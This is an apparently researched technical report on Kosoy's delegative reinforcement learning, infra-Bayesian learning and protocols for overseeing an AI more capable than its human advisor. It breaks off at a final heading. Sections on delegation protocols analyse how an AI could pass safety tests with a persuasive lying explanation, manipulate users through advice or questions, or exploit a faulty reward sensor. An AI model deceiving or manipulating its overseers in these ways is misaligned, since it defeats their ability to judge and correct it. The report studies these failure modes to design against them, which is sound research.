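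An ε-sane advisor can never accept a permanent loss, so it must go straight to the valves and never waste an hour. The same is true of the locally sane advisor of the previous section. But such an advisor would save the dam in three hours without help, so the theorem covers this danger only if the advisor can remove it alone.

This is a serious gap if the agent is being built to remove such dangers. In the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy gives the example of an AI meant to block other AI systems with harmful goals, which the advisor cannot do alone. She had addressed the problem in November 2017 in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (delegative reinforcement learning).

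### Safe, dangerous and corrupt states

Kosoy defines a catastrophe environment as a finite Markov decision process in which every state is dangerous, safe or corrupt. In dangerous states a catastrophe is impending, and in safe states the danger has passed. Corrupt states are those described in the previous section.

A mitigation policy follows two rules. In a dangerous state, it takes only actions that have no chance of leading to a corrupt state. In a safe state, it takes only actions that are certain to lead to another safe state. The policy is proper if it also reaches a safe state with probability 1 from every dangerous state. Its expected mitigation time, τ, is the average number of steps this takes:

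τ = sum over n of n × (probability of first reaching a safe state at step n).

The value-leak rate, δ, measures how fast long-run value can drain away in a dangerous state. For each action there,

actual probabilities of the next state = (1−δ) × (probabilities without the catastrophe) + δ × (any probabilities at all).

For the dam, δ is 0.001. Kosoy splits the advisor's behaviour in the same way, so in a dangerous state the advisor may do anything at all with probability δ. She calls the advisor locally (ε, δ)-sane if the best policy is a proper mitigation policy once these δ parts are removed, and the rest of the advisor's behaviour meets three conditions in every safe or dangerous state:

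- The advisor follows the two rules for mitigation policies.
- It takes only actions that preserve long-run value.
- It takes the best policy's action with probability above ε.

The second condition is now much easier to meet in a dangerous state, because it applies to a world without the catastrophe, where a delay does no long-term harm. The advisor can waste any number of hours at the dam, but it can wreck the valves only with probability δ.

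This also partly solves the problem of advisors who occasionally make mistakes. The agent runs its safety test on the advisor's behaviour with the δ part removed, so a rare fatal error in a dangerous state doesn't make that action look acceptable. In a safe state, the advisor's probability of making a fatal error must still be zero.

### Why delay determines the bound

Let α = 1−γ be the discount rate, so the horizon H is 1/α. Kosoy proves that

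normalized regret ≤ C × [max(δ/α, 1) × (τα)^(1/4) + τδ].

Here C depends on the number of hypotheses, on ε and on what the safe states are like, all of which Kosoy holds fixed. In the cases that interest her most, δ is much larger than α, so the catastrophe would be expected to strike many times within the horizon if nobody removed the danger. Also, τα is much smaller than 1, so the best policy removes the danger within a small fraction of the horizon. The bound then simplifies to

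normalized regret ≤ C × δ × τ^(1/4) × α^(−3/4).

Most of this formula comes from the basic regret bound. That bound depends on t, the reward lost to a recoverable error, and Kosoy shows that t is at most 3τ plus a constant here. Without the catastrophe, the agent would therefore lose the reward of about τ^(1/4) × H^(3/4) steps. It could spend all of those steps in danger, with a probability δ of catastrophe at each, so multiplying the number of steps by δ gives the simplified bound.

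A dangerous state can give as much reward as a safe one, so lost reward doesn't necessarily measure time in danger. Kosoy therefore gives the agent two copies of each hypothesis. One copy halves the real rewards. The other gives at most 1/2 per step in danger and 1 per step in safety, so the agent loses at least 1/2 in reward for each step it delays. The agent can't tell the copies apart until it reaches a safe state. To do well under both, it has to get out of danger quickly and end up in a safe state with high real rewards.

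For a given danger, the bound gets worse as the horizon grows. With C = 1, the bound for the dam exceeds 1 once the horizon passes about 7,000 hours (less than ten months), and then it gives no information. For a regret bound of 0.1 over a horizon of 100,000 hours, the chance of a burst must be at most 1 in 74,000 per hour. At that rate, the expected number of bursts over the whole horizon is only 1.4 if nobody acts. The danger must be frequent enough to matter within the horizon but rare enough to leave the agent time to learn.

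Kosoy's agents become more cautious as their horizon grows, and being cautious takes time. She remarks in the same discussion that "obviously catastrophes modify this trade-off". A designer might do better to tune the agent for a shorter horizon until the danger has passed, but the theorem doesn't cover this case, because it guarantees vanishing regret only for a sequence of environments in which the danger becomes rarer as the horizon grows.

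### Finding a code before disaster strikes

Kosoy's example is a search for a secret code of n bits. The agent starts with an empty string and can press 0, 1 or delete. Each keypress that adds or deletes a bit has a probability δ of causing a disaster. Once the string has n bits, pressing 0 or 1 submits it. Submitting the right code ends the danger for good, and submitting a wrong one causes a disaster immediately. The reward is 1 per step until a disaster and 0 afterwards. The agent has a list of N possible codes, one for each hypothesis.

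The advisor can recognize the code but has no idea how to find it:

| String | What the advisor does |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | Presses each key with probability 1/3 |
| Complete but wrong | Deletes the last bit, but submits with probability δ |
| The right code | Submits with probability ε, otherwise deletes the last bit |

The best policy types the code and submits it, so τ is of order n. Kosoy sets α to n⁻⁶ and δ to n⁻⁵, apart from constants. Then δ/α = n is large and τα = n⁻⁵ is small, as the simplified bound requires, and the bound becomes

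δ × τ^(1/4) × α^(−3/4) = n⁻⁵ × n^(1/4) × n^(9/2) = n^(−1/4).

Even the best policy has a disaster probability of about τδ = n⁻⁴, but this is negligible compared with n^(−1/4), so the agent's probability of disaster is also at most of order n^(−1/4).

The advisor alone wanders among 2ⁿ possible codes. It survives for at most about n⁵ steps on average, so it can complete at most about n⁵ different strings. Each code is equally likely to be among them, so the advisor's chance of finding the right one is at most about n⁵/2ⁿ. The table omits constants.

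| Code length | Horizon in steps | Average steps between disasters | Agent's regret bound | Advisor's chance of success, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 billion | 100 million | 0.40 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ | 0.32 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10,000 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁰ | 0.10 | 1 in 10²⁹⁹⁰ |

The bound reaches 0.1 only at n = 10,000. At a billion keypresses per second, the horizon would then last about 32 million years. Halving the bound requires a code 16 times as long and a horizon 17 million times as long.

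The decline is slow partly because of the exponents Kosoy chose. With α = n⁻¹⁰ and δ = n⁻⁹, the same formula gives n^(−5/4), or about 0.003 for a 100-bit code, and the advisor's chance of success is still below one in a trillion. But the horizon for that code increases from 10¹² steps to 10²⁰.

### A short list and an advisor who can check it

The agent succeeds because it has a short list of codes and the advisor can recognize the right one. Suppose the agent samples the hypothesis that a particular code is right. It can type that code by itself, because under every hypothesis the advisor might press any key while the string is incomplete. Under the other hypotheses, though, the advisor would never submit that code, so submitting it fails the safety test and the agent delegates. If the advisor submits the code, the danger is over. If the advisor deletes the last bit, the agent becomes less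 confident in that code, and it can retype the bit and delegate again.

An agent can search very quickly by typing each code in turn and delegating up to 100 times before trying the next. With n = 40, N = 10 and ε = 0.1, this takes at most 2,800 keypresses. The chance that the advisor fails to submit the right code in 100 attempts is about 0.003 per cent, and the total risk of disaster is below 0.004 per cent. The agent therefore succeeds in more than 99.99 per cent of runs, compared with less than 0.01 per cent for the advisor alone. The theorem's bound is 0.40 even with a constant of 1, so it greatly understates what an agent can do here.

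Without the short list, the agent has no advantage. If all 2⁴⁰ codes are equally likely, the agent can test at most one per keypress, and it can expect only about 100 million keypresses before a disaster, so its chance of success is also at most about 1 in 10,000. The bound of n^(−1/4) therefore depends on keeping N fixed as the codes get longer. In Kosoy's 2019 corollary, regret grows slightly faster than N^(3/2). If the same holds here, a list of ten codes multiplies the bound by at least 32, and offsetting that takes a code about a million times as long.

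Kosoy says the result also extends to infinite lists of hypotheses. The regret then depends on the agent's initial belief in the true hypothesis, but she leaves out the details. If the agent spreads its belief evenly over all codes, its belief in the right one is only 2⁻ⁿ. So the agent still needs prior knowledge that singles out a few plausible solutions.

### The code as a plan for the advisor to approve

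Kosoy suggests thinking of each string as a plan of action. The agent writes the plan one bit at a time, and the advisor either approves it by submitting it or sends it back by deleting the last bit. She compares this to AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for an approval-directed agent, which takes the actions its overseer would rate most highly. Kosoy's agent instead tries to prevent the disaster and treats approval as evidence about which plan will do so. If it has discarded every other plan, it submits the remaining one without waiting for approval.

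The advisor can approve or reject at any stage, but in this example only its verdict on a finished plan is informative, because it treats all incomplete plans alike. If it could also tell whether each new bit was right and reliably deleted the wrong ones, it would soon find the code by itself. The example therefore fits problems where a person can recognize a complete solution but can't tell whether a partial one is correct so far.

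The agent can tolerate an advisor that rejects most good plans. With ε = 0.1, the advisor rejects the right code nine times out of ten, which adds only a few steps. Approving a bad plan is much more serious. At n = 40, the advisor does this only once in 100 million times. If a human reviewer did it once in 1,000 times, the chance of a fatal approval in the simple search above would be 59 per cent when the right code comes last, because the agent delegates 900 times on wrong codes. Delegating fewer times per code would lower this risk but make the agent more likely to pass over the right code.

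The example also conflicts with Kosoy's later proposal to keep the agent's behaviour close to the advisor's. Under the previous section's limit of ten times the advisor's probability, the agent's chance of finding a 40-bit code would be below 1 in 1,000, because the advisor's is below 1 in 10,000. A limit loose enough to allow the search would also allow other behaviour that is extremely unlikely for the advisor.

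### What the advisor must do after the danger has passed

In safe states, the advisor must still preserve long-run value without exception. The code example doesn't test this requirement. After the right code has been submitted, no action has any effect, so every advisor meets it. The same is true in the disaster state, which Kosoy formally classifies as safe because no further danger is impending there.

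Kosoy considers the requirement reasonably realistic. In her view, it roughly means that the agent can "rearrange the universe" in a way the advisor would endorse, without destroying much value, leaving no impending catastrophe that the agent could prevent but the advisor couldn't. The rearrangement might even involve the agent creating other agents and then being destroyed. The advisor's later choices would then have no effect, so the requirement would hold trivially. But the new agents would be part of the environment, so the true hypothesis would have to describe their behavior correctly.

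Under this definition, a state also doesn't count as safe unless some action is certain to keep the danger from returning. If the repaired dam still has an unavoidable one-in-a-billion chance per hour of cracking again, the repaired state isn't safe, and the best policy isn't a proper mitigation policy. A designer could ignore the remaining risk if it were negligible over the horizon. That would be harder to justify for a danger such as nuclear war, which people have to keep preventing year after year.

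## Learning when no hypothesis is exactly true: the infra-Bayesian extension

Realizability is the first assumption of Kosoy's delegation theorems to fail in practice, because the true environment is almost never on the agent's list of hypotheses. Since about 2020, Kosoy, Alexander Appel and others have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

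### Why the true environment is never on the list

To use a hypothesis, an agent has to work out its consequences and find a good policy for it, so the hypothesis must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. The real world is not simpler, because it contains other computers, people and the agent's own hardware. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the theory, calls this limit irreflexivity. Other agents make the problem worse, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him and Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation ever finishes.

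A commenter on that introduction objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose a learner faces one of two functions. The first gives the size of a network's largest group of mutually connected points, and the second gives the size of its largest group of mutually unconnected points. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can find out which one it faces by asking about a single network of n points that are all connected to each other. The first function gives n and the second gives 1. Another commenter accepted the example but called it contrived. A useful list must be feasible to learn from and possible to write down without already knowing everything. Such a list is very unlikely to also contain an exact description of the universe.

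A list of hypotheses can be good enough even if none of them is true. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, while the flips actually alternate between heads and tails. It will soon predict heads with a probability of about 1/2, which is the best it can do under its assumption. But if the coin gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the agent's prediction never converges. By the end of each run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, but the next run is twice as long and contains only the other side.

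### How the safety test can approve a fatal action

A bad approximation can lead a delegating agent to make a fatal mistake. Suppose an agent treats one patient and chooses each day between a drug and bed rest. The drug works better, but it kills the patient if they have eaten grapefruit that day, which happens on 1 day in 100. The doctor who advises the agent always asks about grapefruit, but the agent's hypotheses don't include food.

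| | Effect of the drug | How often the doctor gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Best, but fatal after grapefruit | 90% of days without grapefruit, never after grapefruit |
| Hypothesis 1 | Always safe and best | 90% of days |
| Hypothesis 2 | Always fatal | Never |

When the agent first draws hypothesis 1, it plans to give the drug, but it delegates because the doctor would never give the drug under hypothesis 2. The doctor asks about grapefruit, hears that the patient has had none, and gives the drug. This rules out hypothesis 2. From then on, the drug passes the safety test every day, and the agent gives it without delegating. The patient has a 63 per cent chance of dying within 100 days.

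The doctor never made a dangerous choice, and the agent followed its algorithm correctly. The agent gets no warning because it has stopped delegating, so it never sees the doctor withhold the drug.

Hypothesis 1 is only slightly wrong, putting the patient's daily chance of surviving the drug at 100 per cent instead of 99. Some theorems allow for such errors by adding a term to the regret bound that is proportional to the error and to the number of steps. That is little help here, because the 1 per cent daily risk that the hypothesis misses makes death almost certain within a few years. The designer could add grapefruit to the hypotheses, but a faulty batch or an undiagnosed illness could cause the same failure.

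### Beliefs as sets of distributions

A Bayesian agent has to give every possibility a probability, even when it has no basis for choosing one. An infra-Bayesian belief can instead be a set of probability distributions. The agent scores each action by its lowest expected reward across the set, and takes the action with the highest score.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the rule with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No Bayesian belief explains this, because the values of a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black must add up to $100 for each urn. But if someone believes only that the probability of drawing red from the second urn is between 0.3 and 0.7, each bet on that urn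 has a worst-case value of $30, compared with $50 for the first urn. Holding both bets on the second urn guarantees $100, so the rule values the pair at $100.

The set has to be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the worst-case expected reward, because the expected reward under a mixture is an average and can't be lower than the lowest of the values averaged.

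In the full theory, each distribution also has a weight and a constant, which the agent needs to update on observations. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds to the constant the reward it would have received in them. Without this step, a plan that had the best worst case at the start could stop looking best halfway through, even though nothing unexpected had happened.

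### A bet against a good predictor

The introduction to the theory gives an example in which the two kinds of agent decide differently. Two yes-or-no questions have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask. The agent can decline to bet, or it can bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong.

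A Bayesian agent that sees no link between Omega's choice and its own mistakes expects to be right half the time. It values the bet at

0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05,

and accepts. But Omega knows the answers and can predict the agent's bets, so it asks a question that the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent wins only if it would have been right on both questions, which has a probability of 1/4. Its true expected result is

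0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

An infra-Bayesian agent can be certain that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no while assuming nothing about how Omega chooses. Its set of distributions then includes the case in which Omega chooses as badly for the agent as possible, so betting has a worst-case value of −$0.475. Declining is worth $0 under every distribution, so the agent declines.

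If Omega actually chose by tossing a coin, this caution would cost the agent 5 cents a round. An agent that plays repeatedly can avoid most of this loss if it also has the hypothesis that every bet has at least an even chance of winning, which it can test by betting for a while.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

In this theory, a hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. It is true if the actual distribution always lies in the set, even if that distribution changes from day to day or depends on what the agent did before. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but a hypothesis can give only a range of possibilities for what people will do.

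Kosoy's traffic light example shows how an agent can plan with such a hypothesis. Two roads leave a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Suppose 800 drivers leave the residential area each day and 400 use the crossing road, but nobody can predict how the 800 will divide between the beach and the cinema. Each set of lights has a 60-second cycle, and Kosoy assumes there are no queues.

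| Red light on the beach road | Red light on the cinema road | Total waiting time if all 800 go to the beach | Total if all 800 go to the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 9,333 seconds | 17,333 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 12,000 seconds | 12,000 seconds |

The second setting has the best worst case, and the agent can find it without knowing anything about films, the weather or drivers' habits.

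Several hypotheses can be true at once. If an urn contains 20 red balls, "at most 25 are red" and "at most 50 are red" are both true, but the first is more useful. Realizability now requires only that the list contain some true hypothesis. This is easy to satisfy, because the hypothesis that anything can happen is always true. But that hypothesis gives no useful guarantee, so a designer still needs true hypotheses that are precise enough to be useful.

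### What the regret bounds guarantee

Regret in this theory compares the agent with the best worst-case value under a true hypothesis. If v(x) is the worst-case expected reward of action x under that hypothesis, then

regret = T × (the largest v(x)) − (the agent's expected total reward over T rounds).

The bound must hold for every true hypothesis and every environment that fits it. If several hypotheses are true, the agent must therefore earn about as much as the highest reward it could guarantee by knowing any one of them. In the urn example, it would have to match what it could guarantee if it knew that at most 25 balls were red.

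This standard is lower than the payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight, which theorists often use as the standard for adversarial environments. Appel and Kosoy point out that the higher standard cannot be met in some environments with several states, because regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length.

For choices among slot machines or similar options, Kosoy (2024) proves a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The hypotheses must impose linear constraints on the distribution of outcomes, as in the traffic example, where the expected numbers of trips to the beach and the cinema add up to a fixed number.

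Appel and Kosoy extend this to a general theory. Their algorithm has one part that predicts outcomes and another that chooses actions. The predictor works like a betting market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. If a hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it, its bettor makes money on average. The market sets its odds so that total wealth never changes. No bettor can then profit indefinitely, which limits how often the predictions can conflict with a true hypothesis.

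But a market can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis is that an action earns at least 0.7, and the action earns 0.8. A market that kept predicting 0.9 would never contradict the hypothesis, but it would overestimate the reward. The algorithm therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, which makes money whenever the market predicts more reward than the agent receives.

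To choose an action, the agent looks for a mix of actions that either earns nearly as much as any plausible hypothesis promises or yields evidence against the hypotheses that promise more. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much reward even the best mix can lose per round to hypotheses that it can't distinguish from the current predictions. For a list of N hypotheses and a failure probability δ, the bound is

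regret ≤ 2T × (coefficient at precision ε) + √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))) + 2Tδ, where ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/T).

Suppose the coefficient equals ε, a favourable case. With 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the regret is at most about 15,000, or 1.5 per cent of the maximum reward. With a million hypotheses, it is at most about 16,600. The number of hypotheses has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm, whereas Kosoy's bound for delegation grows faster than N^(3/2). But adding hypotheses can also raise the coefficient.

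Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to linear constraints and to tasks divided into episodes. Their algorithm may take far too long to run. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a polynomial-time algorithm for one class of linear constraints. They also proved that several small generalizations of this class are NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for them. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

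| Result | What happens in one round | Regret after T rounds | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, linear constraints | One choice | √T × (dimension of the hypotheses)² | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy, linear constraints | One choice | √T × (dimension of the hypotheses) | No |
| Appel and Kosoy, episodes | h steps with S states and A actions, then a reset | h × √(S³AT) | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak, a special linear class | One choice | √T | Yes |

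With 5 states, 2 actions and episodes of 10 steps, the third row gives about 158,000 after a million episodes. The total reward available in an episode is about 1 here, so the average loss is at most about 16 per cent of that reward.

There has been little experimental work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in an environment with unquantifiable uncertainty, but it handles only problems without states.

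### Traps remain unsolved

None of these bounds covers environments with traps. In every row of the table, the agent can guarantee itself the same reward in the next round whatever it has done so far. An action can therefore waste a round or an episode, but it can't reduce the reward the agent can guarantee itself after that. Kosoy has also shown that infra-Bayesian agents can learn in environments that are never reset, but this result excludes traps too, because it requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the unpredictable part of the world does.

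Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory explains well how an agent should behave when traps are possible. Infra-Bayesianism was never meant to solve this problem. Kosoy's overview of her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), lists traps and the failure of realizability as separate problems. It also notes that even approximating the best policy for a Bayesian agent is NP-hard when traps are possible, including when the agent has only a few deterministic hypotheses.

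The two-environment problem from the start of the report is just as hard here, because an ordinary environment is a special case of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. The designer could merge the two environments into a single hypothesis that leaves open which action is the trap. If the agent can toss a coin that nobody can predict, the best worst-case value is then half of the maximum reward. An agent that tosses the coin has no regret by this lower standard, but it still enters the trap half the time.

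Even without traps, an agent with low regret can behave strangely, and a common criticism illustrates this with a hot stove. Suppose an agent knows that touching the stove lowers its reward by 1 per day, while everything else brings it between 0 and 10 per day, unpredictably. It can guarantee itself 0 by never touching the stove. If everything else happens to bring 5 per day, it can touch the stove every day and still earn 4, so its regret relative to that guarantee is negative. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an agent that knows the stove burns and still touches it whenever its other rewards are high enough.

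A more precise hypothesis, that everything else brings at least 5 per day, would rule this out. But it must specify a period over which the agent's luck averages out, and if good and bad spells keep getting longer, they will eventually outlast any fixed period.

Kosoy replied that an agent would touch the stove to explore, and that an agent which never explores can't learn. People who experimented with chemicals may have looked foolish too, but their work led to fertilizers and medicines. A natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis implied a benefit. Kosoy also looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out touching the stove, and proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the environment. She then withdrew the idea, because two hypotheses can be true at once and have no optimal policy in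 common. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses may have to touch the stove occasionally.

That is acceptable for a burn, but not for an action that might be fatal, so an agent that has to keep exploring still needs an advisor.

### Why delegation does not carry over directly

No regret bound for delegation with infra-Bayesian hypotheses appears to have been published as of late 2026. The grapefruit example shows one obstacle. One true hypothesis is that the drug is safe whenever the doctor chooses to give it, and that anything might happen if the agent gives it alone. This hypothesis also covers faulty batches and undiagnosed illnesses, but an agent that relies on it can never give the drug without the doctor, so it never delegates less often.

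Suppose the list also contains a more precise hypothesis, also true, that the drug is safe on days without grapefruit. A true but vague hypothesis never conflicts with the evidence, so the agent in Kosoy's 2019 paper could not discard it, and the drug would fail the safety test forever. If the agent instead ignored vague hypotheses whenever a more precise one fit the evidence, it could give the drug after grapefruit, because the hypothesis that the drug is always safe fits the evidence until the agent first does so.

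Algorithms for slot machines avoid this dilemma through optimism. They act on the most promising hypothesis that fits the evidence and drop it if the rewards fall short. Acting on a false hypothesis wastes a few rounds on a slot machine, but with the drug it could kill the patient.

The proof would also need a new way to limit the number of delegations. Kosoy's limit depends on how much each delegation reduces the entropy of the agent's beliefs. If a hypothesis gives only a range for the probability that the advisor takes an action, Bayes' rule no longer determines how much the agent should learn from seeing that action. The betting market might replace this part of the argument, since it limits prediction errors without requiring exact probabilities. However, it does so only for actions the agent chooses, and the agent needs to know that an action is fatal before trying it.

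One possible simplification is to model the advisor exactly and leave only the rest of the world open. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests that, with enough computing power, a learner could include a human mind among its hypotheses without coming close to including the whole world. The point was about systems that imitate people, but it also applies to advisors. However, an exact model of the doctor's mind predicts the doctor's choice only if the agent also knows what the patient said about grapefruit.

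## Delegation protocols for an AI more capable than its advisor

Even an exact model of an advisor shows only what the advisor would do, and a much more capable AI will often consider plans that the advisor cannot judge. Kosoy has proposed several protocols for this situation as part of her learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she set out in 2018 and updated in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The programme's goal is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let a designer prove that an AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues its user's goals.

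Kosoy wants a proof because there may be only one chance to get a powerful AI right, and test results from weaker systems might not carry over. The proof would usually be a regret bound, with a reward that represents what the user wants. The advisor is now the user, so the AI has to learn from the same person what is safe and what is worth doing.

### Plain delegation with a human user

Delegative reinforcement learning is the only one of these protocols with a proven regret bound, but its assumptions fit a human user poorly. The user must be ready to take over at any step. Letting the user take ten steps at a time would be more practical, but a user who takes the best action with probability 0.1 at each step takes the best sequence of ten with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The horizon that the 2019 bound requires is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the probability of taking the best action, so it would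 become roughly a billion times as long.

The theorem also assumes that an action has the same effect whether the user or the AI takes it. But people remember what they have done and may behave differently afterwards.

A user's behaviour also reveals little about goals the user can't achieve. Kosoy gives the example of a $100 bet on a chess game against Garry Kasparov. Most people would decline because they expect to lose. An AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell from this whether they want the money, or whether they object to playing chess. A reward signal can help, because judging a result is often much easier than producing it. But people find it hard to give accurate rewards for long-term goals, and the signal becomes wrong if someone corrupts the user or the channel.

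### A plan for a nuclear reactor

In the comments on the 2018 agenda, AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor asked why one should expect an advisor to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take the best one, since the advisor would need to understand much of the AI's reasoning. Kosoy agreed that a user who took over halfway through a plan might not know how to continue it. She suggested that the user keep a diary of their reasoning and that the AI update it when it acted.

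Taylor replied that this solved only part of the problem. If the AI was carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, a user who didn't understand reactors could not act sensibly. The AI could explain the plan in the diary, but that would amount to requiring transparency. Kosoy answered that transparency would follow from delegation itself, because the user would not build a reactor without seeing an explanation, so the AI would not build one without the user seeing an explanation either.

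Suppose the AI has two hypotheses about a design, and the user behaves as follows:

| | No explanation in the diary | Explanation in the diary |
|---|---|---|
| The design works | Never builds | Builds 20% of the time |
| The design melts down | Never builds | Never builds |

The theorem's safety test supports the first part of Kosoy's argument. Building without an explanation fails the test under both hypotheses, so the AI won't do it.

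However, the 2019 theorem doesn't imply that the AI will write an explanation. If the design works and the explanation takes 100 steps to write, building immediately gives 100 more steps of electricity, so it is the only long-run optimal action and a user who waits for an explanation is not ε-sane. The argument depends on the looser condition Kosoy has suggested, that the user sometimes takes a "good enough" action. An AI designed for that condition could write the explanation and then delegate the decision. If the design works, the user approves it after five delegations on average. After 20 refusals, the AI's belief that the design works falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent.

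The explanation must also be honest. Kosoy considers an AI that proposes changes to its own program, and argues that its explanations would be honest because it would choose them from those the user might have written. But the safety test applies to one action at a time. If each action is a keystroke and the user might press any key, the AI can write any text, including a persuasive lie. If each action is a complete explanation, the AI can't write a correct one alone, because a user who doesn't understand reactors could never write it.

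The theorem therefore works with keystrokes only if no explanation could persuade the user to build a faulty reactor. Suppose a misleading explanation would make the user approve a faulty design 20 per cent of the time, the same rate as for a good design. Building then passes the safety test under both hypotheses, and an AI that draws the hypothesis that the design works will build it without asking. Asking would not help, because the user's answer would be equally likely under both hypotheses. Kosoy's argument thus gives the AI a reason to explain itself only if the user can already tell good explanations from bad ones.

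Some faults might also appear only decades later, when nobody can correct them. Kosoy accepted that where traps make testing impossible, the AI has to rely on human judgement learned from the advisor.

### Limiting how far the AI departs from the user's behaviour

Quantilal control, which Kosoy introduced in 2018, allows for a reward that is sometimes wrong. It builds on Taylor's 2015 work on quantilization, which limits how strongly an AI optimizes a goal that may be misstated.

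Let Z(s) be the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s. The AI chooses the policy with the highest score, where

score = average observed reward − η × (largest ratio of the AI's Z(s) to the user's Z(s) over all states).

Here η is an upper bound on the average amount by which the observed reward overstates the true reward while the user is in control. In the worst case, the whole error lies in the state that the AI visits most often relative to how often the user does. The AI's true reward is therefore at least as high as the score.

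In the shower example from the section on corrupted rewards, cleaning well earns 0.8 and the sensor reads 1 in the shower, where the true reward is 0. Suppose tidying slowly earns 0.5 and the robot can divide its time among these activities however it likes. The user spends 1 per cent of the time in the shower, so η is 0.01.

| Policy | Cleaning well | Tidying slowly | Shower | Observed reward | Largest ratio | Score |
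|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0.535 | 1 | 0.525 |
| Highest observed reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Quantilal | 90.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 0.818 | 9.1 | 0.727 |

The quantilal robot still wastes some time in the shower, but it earns much more true reward than the user. It does not need to know which state has the faulty reading.

Kosoy proved that when rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step, some optimal policy of this kind depends only on the current state. She also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates such a policy to any precision, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives one that finds it exactly. These results assume that the AI already knows the environment and how often the user visits each state.

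Kosoy planned to combine quantilal control with delegation, so that the AI would learn the user's policy as it went along and the user would no longer have to be ε-sane. Regret would then be measured against the best quantilal score, with an added term proportional to how often the user falls into traps.

This requires the user to fall into traps only rarely. Kosoy suggested that humanity has avoided traps mainly because a small group can rarely do irreversible harm to everyone. Taylor objected that people dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals and the threat of nuclear war by thinking ahead. If Taylor is right, a record of avoiding traps in familiar conditions is weak evidence about what users would do with technology that only an AI could invent.

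### Letting the user learn from the AI

The 2018 agenda also proposes learning by teaching, in which an advisor gives advice and an operator acts on it. The AI can leave both people in charge, replace the advisor, or replace the operator and act directly.

Suppose the operator's task is to match the points of two networks so that their connections agree. If the operator usually fails, an AI that only watches may never work out the task. An AI that can also give advice can guess the task, suggest a matching, and see whether the operator accepts it. Once it has identified the task, it can do the work alone.

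Advice can also manipulate the operator, so the AI must learn from the two people which advice is safe, just as it learns which actions are safe. Kosoy outlined the protocol but did not prove a regret bound for it. The reactor problem remains because the operator still has to recognize good advice.

### Asking about the user's values

Dialogic reinforcement learning is a later proposal in which the AI asks the user questions about the world and the user's values. It writes each question in a formal language and adds an explanation in ordinary language. The user can reject the explanation if it seems inaccurate, or decline to answer.

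The user might then say how bad a radiation leak would be and which laws of physics they trust, and leave the AI to calculate whether a reactor design would leak, rather than judge the design themselves. Kosoy wants to prove that the AI's results approach the best possible, as judged by the user's beliefs and values. Those beliefs can refer to calculations that only the AI has the computing power to do.

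The AI starts with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and departs from it only as it learns what is safe. It can predict some of the advisor's answers instead of asking. Before an irreversible step, it explains the consequences of each choice and asks the advisor to commit to an answer.

Questions can also manipulate the user. Kosoy's defence is quantilisation, which relies on useful questions being much easier to find than harmful ones. Suppose a safe source of random questions produces a useful one 1 time in 1,000 and a harmful one 1 time in a billion. An AI that picks at random from the best thousandth of these questions asks a harmful one at most 1 time in a million. Over 10,000 questions, the risk is at most about 1 per cent. If harmful questions were as common as 1 in 10,000, the risk from a single question could be as high as 10 per cent.

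To counter misleading explanations, Kosoy suggested having the AI argue against its own translation of each question. A commenter objected that the design had many parts and might benefit from a proof that it answers some simpler formal question. Kosoy wasn't sure that such a reduction was possible, because alignment seems to touch on many aspects of the world. Most parts of the design reflect assumptions about the user, such as that they can be manipulated, but the baseline policy reflects the assumption that the world is not entirely secure. She called the protocol preliminary and proved no theorem for it.

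### Doing no worse than the user would alone

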